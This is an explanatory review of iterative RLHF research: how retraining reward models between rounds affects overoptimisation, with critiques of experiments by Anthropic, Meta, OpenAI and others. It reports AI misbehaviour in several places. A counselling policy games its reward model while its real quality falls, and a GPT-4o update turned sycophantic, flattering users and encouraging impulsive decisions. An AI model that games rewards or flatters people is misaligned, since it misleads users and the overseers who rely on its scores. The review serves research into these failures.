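*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also compares methods at the same number of labels, in a much larger language-model experiment. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the preferences. The "offline" method collected all its pairs from the SFT model. After every 25,600 labels, the "periodic" method trained a new reward model on all the pairs so far and a new policy starting from the SFT model. That policy then generated the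 next set of responses. With one label for each of the 200,000 training prompts, this comes to almost eight rounds.

Periodic training achieved a higher win rate against the SFT model than offline training did with the same number of labels, so the source of the responses must matter. But the researchers report the gain only as a curve, and they trained with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler method than PPO. They also kept the checkpoint with the best win rate on a separate set of prompts. The result shows that several rounds can produce a better policy, but it is little evidence of whether training was more stable.

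Asghari and colleagues did better still by updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, without restarting either. Earlier versions of this approach had improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. The fix was a small change to the training signal for a response Y compared with another response Y′:

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

Suppose the reward model gives Y a 60% chance of being preferred. Without the extra term ε, Y gets a signal of 0.10 and Y′ gets −0.10. If ε is 0.02, the signals become 0.12 and −0.08, so on balance training slightly reinforces what the policy already writes.

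This limits how far Wolf and colleagues' advice to restart generalises. Their policies went through 6,000 PPO steps between reward-model updates and had often overoptimised before any new labels arrived. Continuing from the previous policy may be much safer if new labels arrive before that policy overoptimises.

The most efficient method also chose which responses to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small output layers predicted the preference for every possible pair. The researchers requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training with 200,000. (The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond its data.)

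### Small models and a noiseless judge

Small models make it practical to compare many setups, but they are poor for predicting the numbers at larger sizes. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models overoptimised later, so the 200-nat limit from Wolf and colleagues' first round shouldn't carry over to them. Some of the rankings between setups may change too. Ensembles looked hardly worthwhile with 70-million-parameter reward models but much better with 160 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards.

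The simulated labels in that experiment also had no random errors. Suppose human annotators each choose the worse response 16% of the time, independently of each other. They would agree about 73% of the time, close to the rate among OpenAI's labellers. As a rough rule for close comparisons, random errors at a rate e increase the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.2 here. By this estimate, 1,000 human labels would be about as informative as 450 noiseless ones. Pooling might therefore help even more than it did in the simulation, because errors in separate labels tend to average out.

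Asghari and colleagues did include this kind of noise by drawing each choice at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring response was sometimes preferred.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with. The gold reward model both supplies the labels and measures the result, so in every round the proxy learns the gold model's mistakes, and the gold curve shows them as improvement. Neither language-model experiment can detect this. They show that a reward model can come to match a fixed gold model, which is easier than tracking what people want.

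An experiment with a separate benchmark had a less encouraging result. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reply to patients as a counsellor. They used a form of GRPO and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising for 200 steps, but the model's score on MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay".

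In another run, a language model looked for such habits during training and wrote penalties for them. Baldo and colleagues used that run to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred response had none of the listed habits and the rejected response had at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, retrained the reward model and trained a policy on it. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the policy's bad habits were new.

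The reward model's accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.5% to 78.6% after retraining, so ordinary testing would have revealed neither the repair nor the remaining weaknesses. The result covers only one update, and the way the researchers chose the pairs may have contributed to the failure. A preferred response also had to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model, so the new data could correct the listed habits while reinforcing the original model's other mistakes. New labels from psychologists would have tested retraining more fairly.

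Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can reinforce errors, because the policy determines which responses the reward model learns from next. In a small simulation, they used a small network as the reward model and trained it on correct values for only the 50 most recent examples. The policy first moved towards the best behaviour and then drifted away over 4,000 rounds. Drift was especially likely when the network was too simple to represent the true reward, and larger networks often reduced it.

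Their remedy takes into account how the reward model is changing. In its simplest form, the policy maximises

r_new(x, y) + γ[r_new(x, y) − r_old(x, y)]

where r_old is the score before the latest update. Suppose the update lowers response A's score from 2.0 to 1.5 and raises response B's from 1.2 to 1.4. The latest reward model still prefers A. With γ at 1, A gets 1.0 and B gets 1.6, so the policy moves towards B. A falling score suggests that the reward model had overrated the response and may not have finished correcting itself.

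Gauthier and colleagues tried a version of this for preference pairs over 500 rounds with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each round the policy generated eight responses and learned from the one with the highest score, which is closer to best-of-N than to PPO. A frozen copy of the Llama model provided the preference labels. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, another language model preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the standard policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the judge's preferences to calculate the correction won by 440 to 256, but with human judges it would need extra labels for the responses being considered. Both comparisons are between policies whose reward models were repeatedly retrained, so they don't show whether retraining for 500 rounds was better or worse than keeping the reward model frozen.

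## Several rounds with human preference labels

A few developers have published accounts of training in which people, rather than a gold reward model, supplied the labels and judged the final policies. This training is more realistic than a simulation, but its results are harder to interpret because the developers were trying to build good assistants and changed many things at once.

### How people judged heavily optimised policies

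In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used PPO with a range of KL penalties to train language models to write summaries, which people then judged.

Stiennon and colleagues found that mild optimisation against a reward model improved summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and its predictions eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall using a gold reward model to simulate the human judge. Since Stiennon and colleagues used human judges, a flaw in a simulated judge can't explain their result.

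An ordinary accuracy test would probably have given little warning, because the accuracy of the paper's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was close to 66.9%, the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

Chaudhari and colleagues trace the problem to the reward model's training data. The initial model's responses are mostly poor, so the reward model sees few good ones and becomes miscalibrated at high scores. Researchers collect new labels on a later policy's responses to give the reward model more good examples.

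### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in 2022. Crowd workers chatted with a model, saw two responses at every turn and picked the more helpful one. The starting model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic had trained it to behave as if a prompt had asked it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The researchers collected helpfulness comparisons from three sources. They trained their final reward model on all the data and tested it on held-out pairs from each source.

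| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Starting model, with a reward model picking the best of several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 | 70% |
| Successive PPO policies | 22,000 | 67% |

The researchers collected the PPO comparisons over about five weeks. Roughly once a week, they had crowd workers compare responses from their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those models to train new policies. Because PPO had trained the policies to earn high scores, most of the new comparisons would be between high-scoring responses, which were rare in the original data.

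PPO also makes a policy's responses less varied, which could make the new data less varied too. To limit this, Bai and colleagues simultaneously deployed policies from different rounds and different points in training.

Every round restarted from the initial model, with a new reward model and a new policy. In a later simulation, Wolf and colleagues found that restarting was the safest option, but Bai and colleagues never compared it with continuing from the previous policy.

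The fall in accuracy from 74% to 67% may only mean that the later pairs were closer in quality, which is how Bai and colleagues interpret it. If all the pairs in a test set had the same true score gap, shrinking that gap by only about a third, from 1.05 to 0.71, would lower even a perfect reward model's accuracy from 74% to 67%.

For this question, it would be more useful to know how accurately an early reward model, trained only on the starting model's responses, predicts the labels on the later PPO pairs. If its accuracy were well below 67%, that would mean the new labels had taught the final model something about those responses. The researchers report only the final model's accuracy on the three sets.

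### Repeated and one-off collection with equal data

Bai and colleagues measured preferences between policies with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If policy A's rating is d points above policy B's, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means people prefer A about 64% of the time. A difference of 1 in reward-model score corresponds to about 174 points.

Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy from the weekly loop to one trained without the PPO comparisons. But its reward model was trained on about 20% more data and could process conversations twice as long. Its PPO run also used each sample four times instead of once. The researchers had found that reusing samples usually made training more stable, so any gain in stability could have come from PPO's settings.

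The researchers then ran a fairer test. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and another using about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Both runs used the same total number of comparisons and the same settings, and covered only helpfulness. Crowd workers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

Bai and colleagues plot these ratings as curves and don't print the values. They also report that crowd workers preferred responses from the weekly loop's policy to those of professional writers, whom Anthropic had hired to write good responses, about 57% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of about 49 points. They warn that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks.

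The equal-data comparison is good evidence that the source of the preference comparisons matters as well as their number. It supports the similar finding by Asghari and colleagues, who used simulated preferences. It doesn't show that responses from PPO policies were responsible for the result, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 selection. A mixture without the PPO comparisons might have done just as well.

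The two runs also used different prompts, since the researchers took most of PPO's prompts from each run's own comparisons. The policy trained on the mixture therefore practised on prompts from conversations with better models. Label quality may have differed too, because the group of crowd workers changed during the project, and the researchers think its quality probably improved. Each dataset had only one run, so the comparison is little evidence of how reliably PPO would succeed.

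### How a policy's replies become new prompts

New labels did not make the reward model's scores trustworthy throughout PPO. When Bai and colleagues converted the final policies' scores into Elo points, the reward model predicted much higher ratings than the crowd workers gave.

A significant part of the overestimate came from a difference in the prompts. During training, the researchers measured the reward on held-out conversations that other models had helped to write, and the policy added only the last reply. In the crowd workers' tests, the competing policies had also written the earlier replies. The researchers found this by scoring the crowd workers' conversations with the reward model as well.

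PPO keeps its training prompts fixed, but in a long conversation each reply becomes part of the next prompt. Changing the policy's replies therefore also changes the prompts that the reward model would be given in real use. A test can't measure this shift if it scores only the final reply in a conversation whose earlier replies came from someone else.

Adding up score gaps can also exaggerate a policy's progress. Suppose the reward model scores policy A 2 points above B, and B 2 points above C. Under the formula, people should prefer the higher-scoring policy in each pair 88% of the time, and should prefer A to C, which are 4 points apart, 98% of the time. Even if both 88% predictions are right, the true rate for A over C could be lower. People may choose B over C for one reason and A over B for another, and the effects of the two reasons need not add together.

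Bai and colleagues also checked whether the reward model ranked responses correctly but exaggerated the gaps between them. They recalculated the ratings using only which response it scored higher, and this made little difference. The rest of the overestimate therefore seems to come partly from the reward model ranking responses differently than people did.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta describes a larger project in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The company collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model and rated how much better the chosen one was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

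Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if the model isn't trained on responses from the new policy, so it recommends collecting fresh preference data before each new round of tuning. It cites earlier research for this and doesn't report how accurate an old reward model was on the new policy's responses.

The paper plots accuracy as the data grew from batch to batch, but doesn't give the values. Accuracy generally rose with more data and with larger reward models, and had not levelled off by the end. The final helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness test pairs, and the final safety model scored 64.5% on the safety pairs.

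Those averages hide large differences between clear and close pairs.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

As the policy improved, annotators rated many more pairs as close. Suppose an early batch has 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of its pairs in the four groups, from clearest to closest, and a late batch has 10%, 20%, 35% and 35%. The final helpfulness model would be 65.6% accurate on the early batch and 62.0% on the late one, even though its accuracy within each group is the same. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch, so an accuracy near 63% also has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

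### Which Llama 2 versions used PPO

Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with human feedback, V1 to V5, most of them without PPO. *Llama 2* states that Meta used only rejection sampling until V4, and afterwards also applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling produced. This probably means that only V5 used PPO.

Rejection sampling here means that Meta used the reward model to select the best of N responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned the model on the selected responses with supervised training. Meta used rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the responses selected from that model.

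This is a less demanding test of a reward model than PPO is, because the policy stays fixed during selection and annotators may have just labelled many of its responses. We therefore can't infer much from the success of V1 to V4 about whether a refreshed reward model makes PPO more stable.

Up to V3, Meta selected training responses only from the previous version's output, and V3 became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reports a considerable improvement, but gives no figures. Wolf and colleagues' experiment used similar pooling, but for the reward model's preference pairs rather than the responses used to train the policy.

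The PPO stage lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 responses. Meta used a KL penalty and decided when to stop by testing the policy on held-out prompts. Such a short, monitored run would have given the policy little opportunity to exploit the reward model.

Meta also scored its policies with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data, much as Anthropic checked one reward model against another. Meta had not yet seen the two models' scores diverge, and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped. Rejection sampling and early stopping could also explain the agreement, and the two reward models might share mistakes.

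Outside judges rated the policy less favourably than Meta's own reward models did. The reward models' scores showed that the policy had overtaken ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after V3. GPT-4, used as a more neutral judge, gave it a smaller lead but still chose the latest version more than 60% of the time. In the human evaluation of helpfulness, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, a win rate of about 53% excluding ties. The human and GPT-4 tests used different prompts, so the difference between their results may not be entirely due to the judges.

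### What changed between rounds

Much besides the reward model changed over the 14 batches of *Llama 2* data, so each version's improvement may not be due to its better reward model alone.

| | First batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,561 | 249,356 |
| Average response | 159 tokens | 259 tokens |
| Average conversation with its response | 547 tokens | 1,008 tokens |

The last batch was larger than the first six together. Meta had also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, so the prompts, the responses and the amount of data all changed at the same time. The annotators gained experience, and Meta added PPO to the training method, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement from V1 to V5.

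*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a smaller experiment with the same limitation. The researchers had people ask an agent to build various towers and collected 55,000 attempts. They trained a reward model on people's feedback and used it to train a better agent. They then collected feedback on that agent, added it to the earlier data, updated the reward model and trained another agent. They call these two rounds a proof of concept and leave open how much the performance depends on the amount of data.

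To isolate the reward model's effect in a later round, a developer could train two policies, one with the new reward model and one with the old, using the same starting model, prompts and PPO settings. People would then compare the policies, ideally at several points in training and over several random seeds. If the run with the old reward model went wrong sooner, the developer could conclude that the new labels had made PPO more stable.

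Meta's published rounds include no such run with the old reward model. The fairer comparison by Bai and colleagues comes closest, because one of its reward models was trained only on the starting model's responses. But they made that comparison only once, and the two PPO runs used different prompts. It can't show whether the benefit of new labels grows, shrinks or disappears over several rounds.

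Each PPO iteration on Meta's largest model took about 330 seconds, so the missing run of 400 iterations would have taken only about 37 hours, though on a large cluster. The human comparisons would have cost extra.

### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Some recent training recipes collect no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. The early reinforcement-learning stages mostly use rewards that a program can check, for tasks such as mathematics and coding. RLHF comes last, as a single run against a frozen public reward model. The team monitors the reward model's score on separate prompts.

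Chang and colleagues ran RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to exploit, and this order gives the model less time to exploit it. This final stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, an automated chat test, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on two of three search tests barely changed, and the third fell from 54.0% to 51.4%. One short run with a fixed reward model can therefore produce large gains on an automated chat test, but the results don't show whether a second run would help or whether people would see the same improvement.

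An update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, shows that new feedback from people can also make a model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew the update in April 2025, days after releasing it. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

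The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each give the candid response 0.5 and the flattering one 1.2. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight, the candid response still wins, by 0.90 to 0.72. If both get 20%, the flattering response wins, by 0.84 to 0.80, which testing the new signals separately would not reveal.

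OpenAI's standard tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. User ratings were a poor safeguard because users can favour agreeable responses. A reward model that predicted such ratings perfectly would pass an accuracy test on them and still train the policy to flatter people.

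GPT-4o's case differs from the overoptimisation that Stiennon and colleagues observed, in which the reward model stopped predicting what people preferred. With GPT-4o, the ratings themselves may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, and collecting more of them would not have corrected it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't name the reinforcement-learning algorithm or report any runs in which it removed one change at a time, so how much of the harm came from the new reward is unknown.

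## Several rounds without new preference labels

New human labels take time and money in every round, so researchers have looked for ways to update a reward model with only the preference pairs they already have. Wang and colleagues proposed one method, MetaRM, in January 2024. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper, describes the same method. The two papers share several authors and report identical win rates for every round, so the later one is not a replication. Their descriptions of the training differ in places. For example, the SFT model was trained on 96,000 conversations in one paper and 52,000 in the other.

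### How MetaRM updates the reward model

Dou and colleagues sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at several points in PPO, and the gaps between the reward model's scores for them shrank as training went on. MetaRM tries to widen these gaps while the reward model continues to learn from the old human labels. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts with several responses to each (five in the experiments). The previous round's policy wrote them, or the SFT model did in round one.
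2. Measure how far apart the reward model's scores for these responses are.
3. Shift the reward model's weights slightly in the direction that widens the gaps.
4. At the shifted weights, calculate the ordinary loss on a batch of old labelled pairs, and find the change in weights that would lower it.
5. Discard the shifted weights and apply that change to the original ones.

After one pass over the old pairs, PPO trains the policy on the updated reward model, and the next round begins.

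For k responses to a prompt, the measure of spread in step 2 is

J = (2/k²) × the sum of σ(|r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)|) over all pairs of responses

Five responses make ten pairs, and 2/k² is 0.08. The logistic function σ is 0.5 for two equal scores and approaches 1 as the gap grows, so J ranges from 0.4, when all five scores are the same, to just under 0.8. Scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 give about 0.44, and scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give about 0.68. Swapping the scores of the best and worst responses would not change J, because the formula uses only the size of each gap.

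If θ stands for the reward model's weights and L for the ordinary loss, steps 3 to 5 are

θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ)

new θ = θ − α∇L(θ′)

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. The step sizes η and α were both 0.000005 in the main experiments.

### Checking the derivation

Both papers argue that MetaRM in effect minimises

L(θ) + η∇L(θ) · ∇J(θ)

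The dot product at the end is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. The researchers derive this expression by writing the gradient at the shifted weights as the gradient with respect to the original weights times the inverse of 1 + η∇²J. They then treat this inverse as a constant and drop it.

But ∇²J is a matrix of second derivatives, with a row and a column for every weight in the reward model, so multiplying by the inverse can change the gradient's direction as well as its length. With such a small η the effect is probably slight. However, the dot product is also multiplied by η, so the derivation drops a correction of the same order as the one it is meant to explain. A direct expansion avoids this:

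∇L(θ′) ≈ ∇L(θ) + η∇²L(θ)∇J(θ)

The mistake affects only the explanation, since the program calculates ∇L(θ′) itself.

The papers also get a sign wrong. They say the dot product is larger when lowering the loss and widening the gaps require similar changes, but lowering the loss means moving against ∇L, so the dot product is negative in that case. Minimising the expression still favours weights at which the two goals agree, as the researchers intended.

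They also claim that the reward model learns more from old pairs that agree with the widening step, but the ordinary loss implies the opposite. A pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice. Suppose the model scores the preferred response in an old pair 0.8 higher than the other, which makes this factor 0.31. If the pair agrees with the widening step, the temporary shift widens the gap, say to 1.0, and the factor falls to 0.27. If the pair conflicts with the step, the shift narrows the gap, say to 0.6, and the factor rises to 0.35.

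Because the program discards the temporary shift, both effects make training work slightly against that shift. Training pushes less in the shift's direction when a pair agrees with it, and pushes back harder when a pair conflicts with it. A simplified calculation that ignores changes in how each weight affects the gap therefore predicts that MetaRM should leave scores slightly closer together than ordinary training would. But Dou and colleagues measured wider gaps with MetaRM. After PPO, most of the ordinary reward model's gaps were below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while MetaRM's were more spread out. The simplified calculation may not hold for a large network, but the published derivation does not explain the wider gaps either.

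### Results by round

The researchers tested MetaRM with Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. After each round, GPT-4 and human judges compared the policy's responses to 100 prompts with the SFT model's. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the MetaRM policy.

| Task | Round | GPT-4: win / tie / loss | People: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
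| Harmlessness | 1 | 44 / 44 / 12 | 48 / 32 / 20 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 65 / 31 / 4 | 63 / 28 / 9 |
| Harmlessness | 3 | 69 / 28 / 3 | 72 / 22 / 6 |
| Harmlessness | 4 | 64 / 31 / 5 | 68 / 27 / 5 |
| Helpfulness | 1 | 39 / 52 / 9 | 44 / 39 / 17 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 62 / 33 / 5 | 65 / 27 / 8 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 73 / 23 / 4 | 69 / 29 / 2 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 67 / 27 / 6 | 65 / 23 / 12 |
| Summaries | 1 | 51 / 11 / 38 | 54 / 16 / 30 |
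| Summaries | 2 | 55 / 15 / 30 | 57 / 12 / 31 |
| Summaries | 3 | 67 / 14 / 19 | 63 / 15 / 22 |
| Summaries | 4 | 78 / 5 / 17 | 77 / 7 / 16 |
| Summaries | 5 | 72 / 8 / 20 | 69 / 12 / 19 |

The early gains are too large to come from chance in the choice of prompts. On helpfulness, GPT-4's win rate rose by 34 points between rounds one and three. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 points, so the gain is roughly five standard errors. The gains on the other two tasks are about four standard errors.

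The declines at the end are much weaker evidence. The win rates judged by GPT-4 fell by 5 or 6 points in the last round of each task, which is about one standard error or less. We should also expect a fall after the best round if luck helped make it the best. One change in the human judgments is harder to dismiss. Human judges preferred the SFT model's response in only 2% of helpfulness comparisons in round three, but in 12% in round four. When GPT-4 was the judge, the rise was much smaller, from 4% to 6%, and with so many results to compare, one large jump could still be luck.

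The training curves also suggest a limit. In round four, the reward kept growing, but perplexity rose before falling slightly. Wang and colleagues concluded that the reward "may not be entirely reliable" by then. Wolf and colleagues' simulated rounds also brought little improvement after the third, though their reward models received new labels every round.

GPT-4's judgments of summaries call for some caution, because the judging prompt printed by Wang and colleagues covers potential harm but not accuracy or coverage. This is less of a concern because the human judges, who also considered quality and usefulness, produced win rates similar to GPT-4's.

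### What the comparison with PPO leaves open

The researchers also compared the best MetaRM round with a single ordinary PPO run.

| Task | MetaRM round | GPT-4: win / tie / loss | People: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 3 | 54 / 31 / 15 | 58 / 24 / 18 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 65 / 30 / 5 | 67 / 28 / 5 |
| Summaries | 4 | 62 / 7 / 31 | 54 / 19 / 27 |

MetaRM won clearly on all three tasks, but its policies came from three or four runs of PPO. Neither paper says whether each run started from the SFT model or from the previous round's policy. If PPO continued from the previous policy and every run was equally long, the best helpfulness policy had three times as much PPO training as the one it beat, which might account for part of its lead. If PPO started again from the SFT model each time, the later policies had no more PPO training than the baseline, and the improvement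 would be much better evidence that updating the reward models helped.

Comparing the policies after round one would have been fairer, since both would have had one PPO run. The papers compare the round-one policy only with the SFT model. Choosing the best round after seeing the results of every round also slightly favours MetaRM.

A better control would be to repeat all the rounds with η set to zero. This would turn MetaRM into ordinary reward-model training on the same old pairs, so any difference from the original results would come from the widening step. Dou and colleagues tested three values of η between 0.000001 and 0.00001, but not zero, and the results barely changed. On helpfulness, MetaRM's win rate against ordinary PPO, as judged by GPT-4, averaged 64.3%, compared with 65% in the main experiment. They interpret this as stability, but the results would also barely change if the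 widening step did very little.

MetaRM's policies gave responses about as varied as those from one PPO run. Dou and colleagues combined two measures of how similar a policy's responses are to each other, so a lower score means more variety. On helpfulness, the best MetaRM policy scored 0.25, ordinary PPO 0.29 and the SFT model 0.04. Wolf and colleagues blamed a loss of variety for the failure of policies that continued from round to round, and by this measure MetaRM's policies had also lost most of the SFT model's variety.

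### Wider gaps and correct rankings

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* showed that nearly equal scores slow training, but larger gaps help PPO only if they mostly favour the better response. Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1.0 and 1.1, and people prefer the first. If the scores become 0.5 and 1.6, J rises and PPO pushes harder toward the worse response.

Dou and colleagues report that in rounds one to three, accuracy on held-out pairs from the original data rose along nearly the same curve as in ordinary training. This is evidence that MetaRM did not damage what the reward model had learned. It doesn't show that the reward model ranks the new policy's responses correctly, because the held-out pairs do not come from that policy.

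In a separate experiment, the researchers used MetaRM to adapt a reward model to unfamiliar prompts. The preference labels still came from Anthropic's data, but the responses for the widening step answered prompts from Oasst1, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. These results are also percentages of wins, ties and losses for MetaRM.

| Prompts | Against the SFT model | Against ordinary PPO |
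|---|---|---|
| Oasst1 (helpfulness) | 48 / 41 / 11 | 39 / 43 / 18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 52 / 35 / 13 | 40 / 34 / 26 |

If each comparison used 100 prompts, MetaRM's 21-point lead over PPO on helpfulness is about three standard errors. Its 14-point lead on harmlessness is less than two standard errors, so it could more easily be due to chance. Both leads are smaller than on the familiar prompts, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the shift in prompts may be responsible.

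These results are for finished policies and don't show how often the reward model was right. Both datasets contain human preference judgements, so the researchers could have measured pairwise accuracy on them without collecting new labels, but they report no such test. Improved accuracy on them would have been much better evidence that MetaRM helps a reward model generalise than wider gaps are.

### Reward Learning on Policy

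Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, use the policy's responses in two other ways. They first train a reward model and a policy as usual, then retrain the reward model using the policy's responses and train a second policy with it. The second policy starts from the SFT model, so its advantage over ordinary PPO can't come from continuing an earlier run.

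One version of the method, RLP-SPG, creates preference pairs without human annotators. The policy writes ten responses to each instruction, and another language model groups those with the same meaning. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If it is at least 0.5, the program keeps the instruction, takes the highest-scoring response from that group as preferred, and takes a random response from outside it as rejected. For example, if six responses give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third, the confidence is 0.6, so the program keeps the instruction and prefers the highest-scoring of the six.

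This assumes that a policy's most common answer is usually its best. If the policy makes the same mistake in six responses out of ten, the new pair teaches the reward model to prefer the mistake. The filter also favours instructions with a narrow range of answers. A request for synonyms of "tenacious" had a confidence of 0.7 and passed, while a question about which fruit to add to a fruit salad had 0.2 and failed. Lang and colleagues note that subjective and creative instructions tend to fail, so the new pairs include fewer of the requests that depend most on people's tastes.

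The other version, RLP-UML, creates no labels. It treats two responses to the same instruction as two views of the same thing, and trains the reward model's internal representations to keep what they share and discard the rest. This is almost the reverse of MetaRM, which pushes the scores of such responses apart. This training could also remove differences in quality that the reward model needs, although the model keeps learning from the human preference pairs at the same time.

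Lang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B policies and compared their responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often each policy won. Language models provided the training preferences and all the final judgements except those in the column for human judges.

| Method | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, human judges | LLMBar | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 47.5% | 57.5% |
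| RLP-UML | 49.1% | 56.5% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| RLP-SPG | 50.2% | 57.4% | 50.5% | 62.5% |

Both versions beat PPO in every test, but by small margins. AlpacaFarm has 805 instructions, so the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. RLP-SPG's gain was 3.4 points with simulated judges and 2.3 with people. The 5-point gain on Vicuna amounts to four of its 80 questions, and AlpacaFarm includes Vicuna's questions, so the tests are not fully independent. The PPO results on AlpacaFarm come from the AlpacaFarm paper, not from a new run alongside the others.

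The synthetic labels were not very accurate. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator agreed with 59% of them, where guessing would give 50%. By the rough rule for random errors in close comparisons, about 31 labels that are wrong 41% of the time carry as much information as one error-free label. The errors are also unlikely to be random. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the new pairs could teach the reward model to favour longer responses.

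A simpler approach is to have the old reward model label the policy's responses, then train a new reward model on those labels. *West-of-N* (2024) describes this kind of self-training as a way to match the reward model's training data to the responses it will score in reinforcement learning. When Lang and colleagues tried it, the labels were 56% accurate and the policy won 48.9% of its AlpacaFarm comparisons, 2.1 points more than with ordinary PPO. This was more than half of RLP-SPG's gain, although the old reward model supplied every new label. Labels from the policy were only 52% accurate, and the resulting policy won 46.0%, slightly less than with PPO.

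### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues propose Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), which gives more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be more likely to generate. This might help because, as they argue, a reward model that can't fit every response well should best fit those the current policy generates.

For a labelled pair with preferred response w and rejected response l, the weight is

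[π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)] × [π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the SFT model that wrote the pair. If the policy has made w three times as likely and l half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight gives, on average, the loss that the reward model would have on labelled pairs from the current policy. This requires knowing how likely the SFT model was to write every response, so it doesn't work directly on preference data from unknown or mixed sources.

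Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reweighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as the number of pairs N grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the best possible loss by no more than

4W × R + W × C × √[(2/N) × ln(2/δ)]

W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and R measures how flexible the reward model is. R shrinks as N grows. In the second term, doubling W means N must be four times as large to give the same guarantee.

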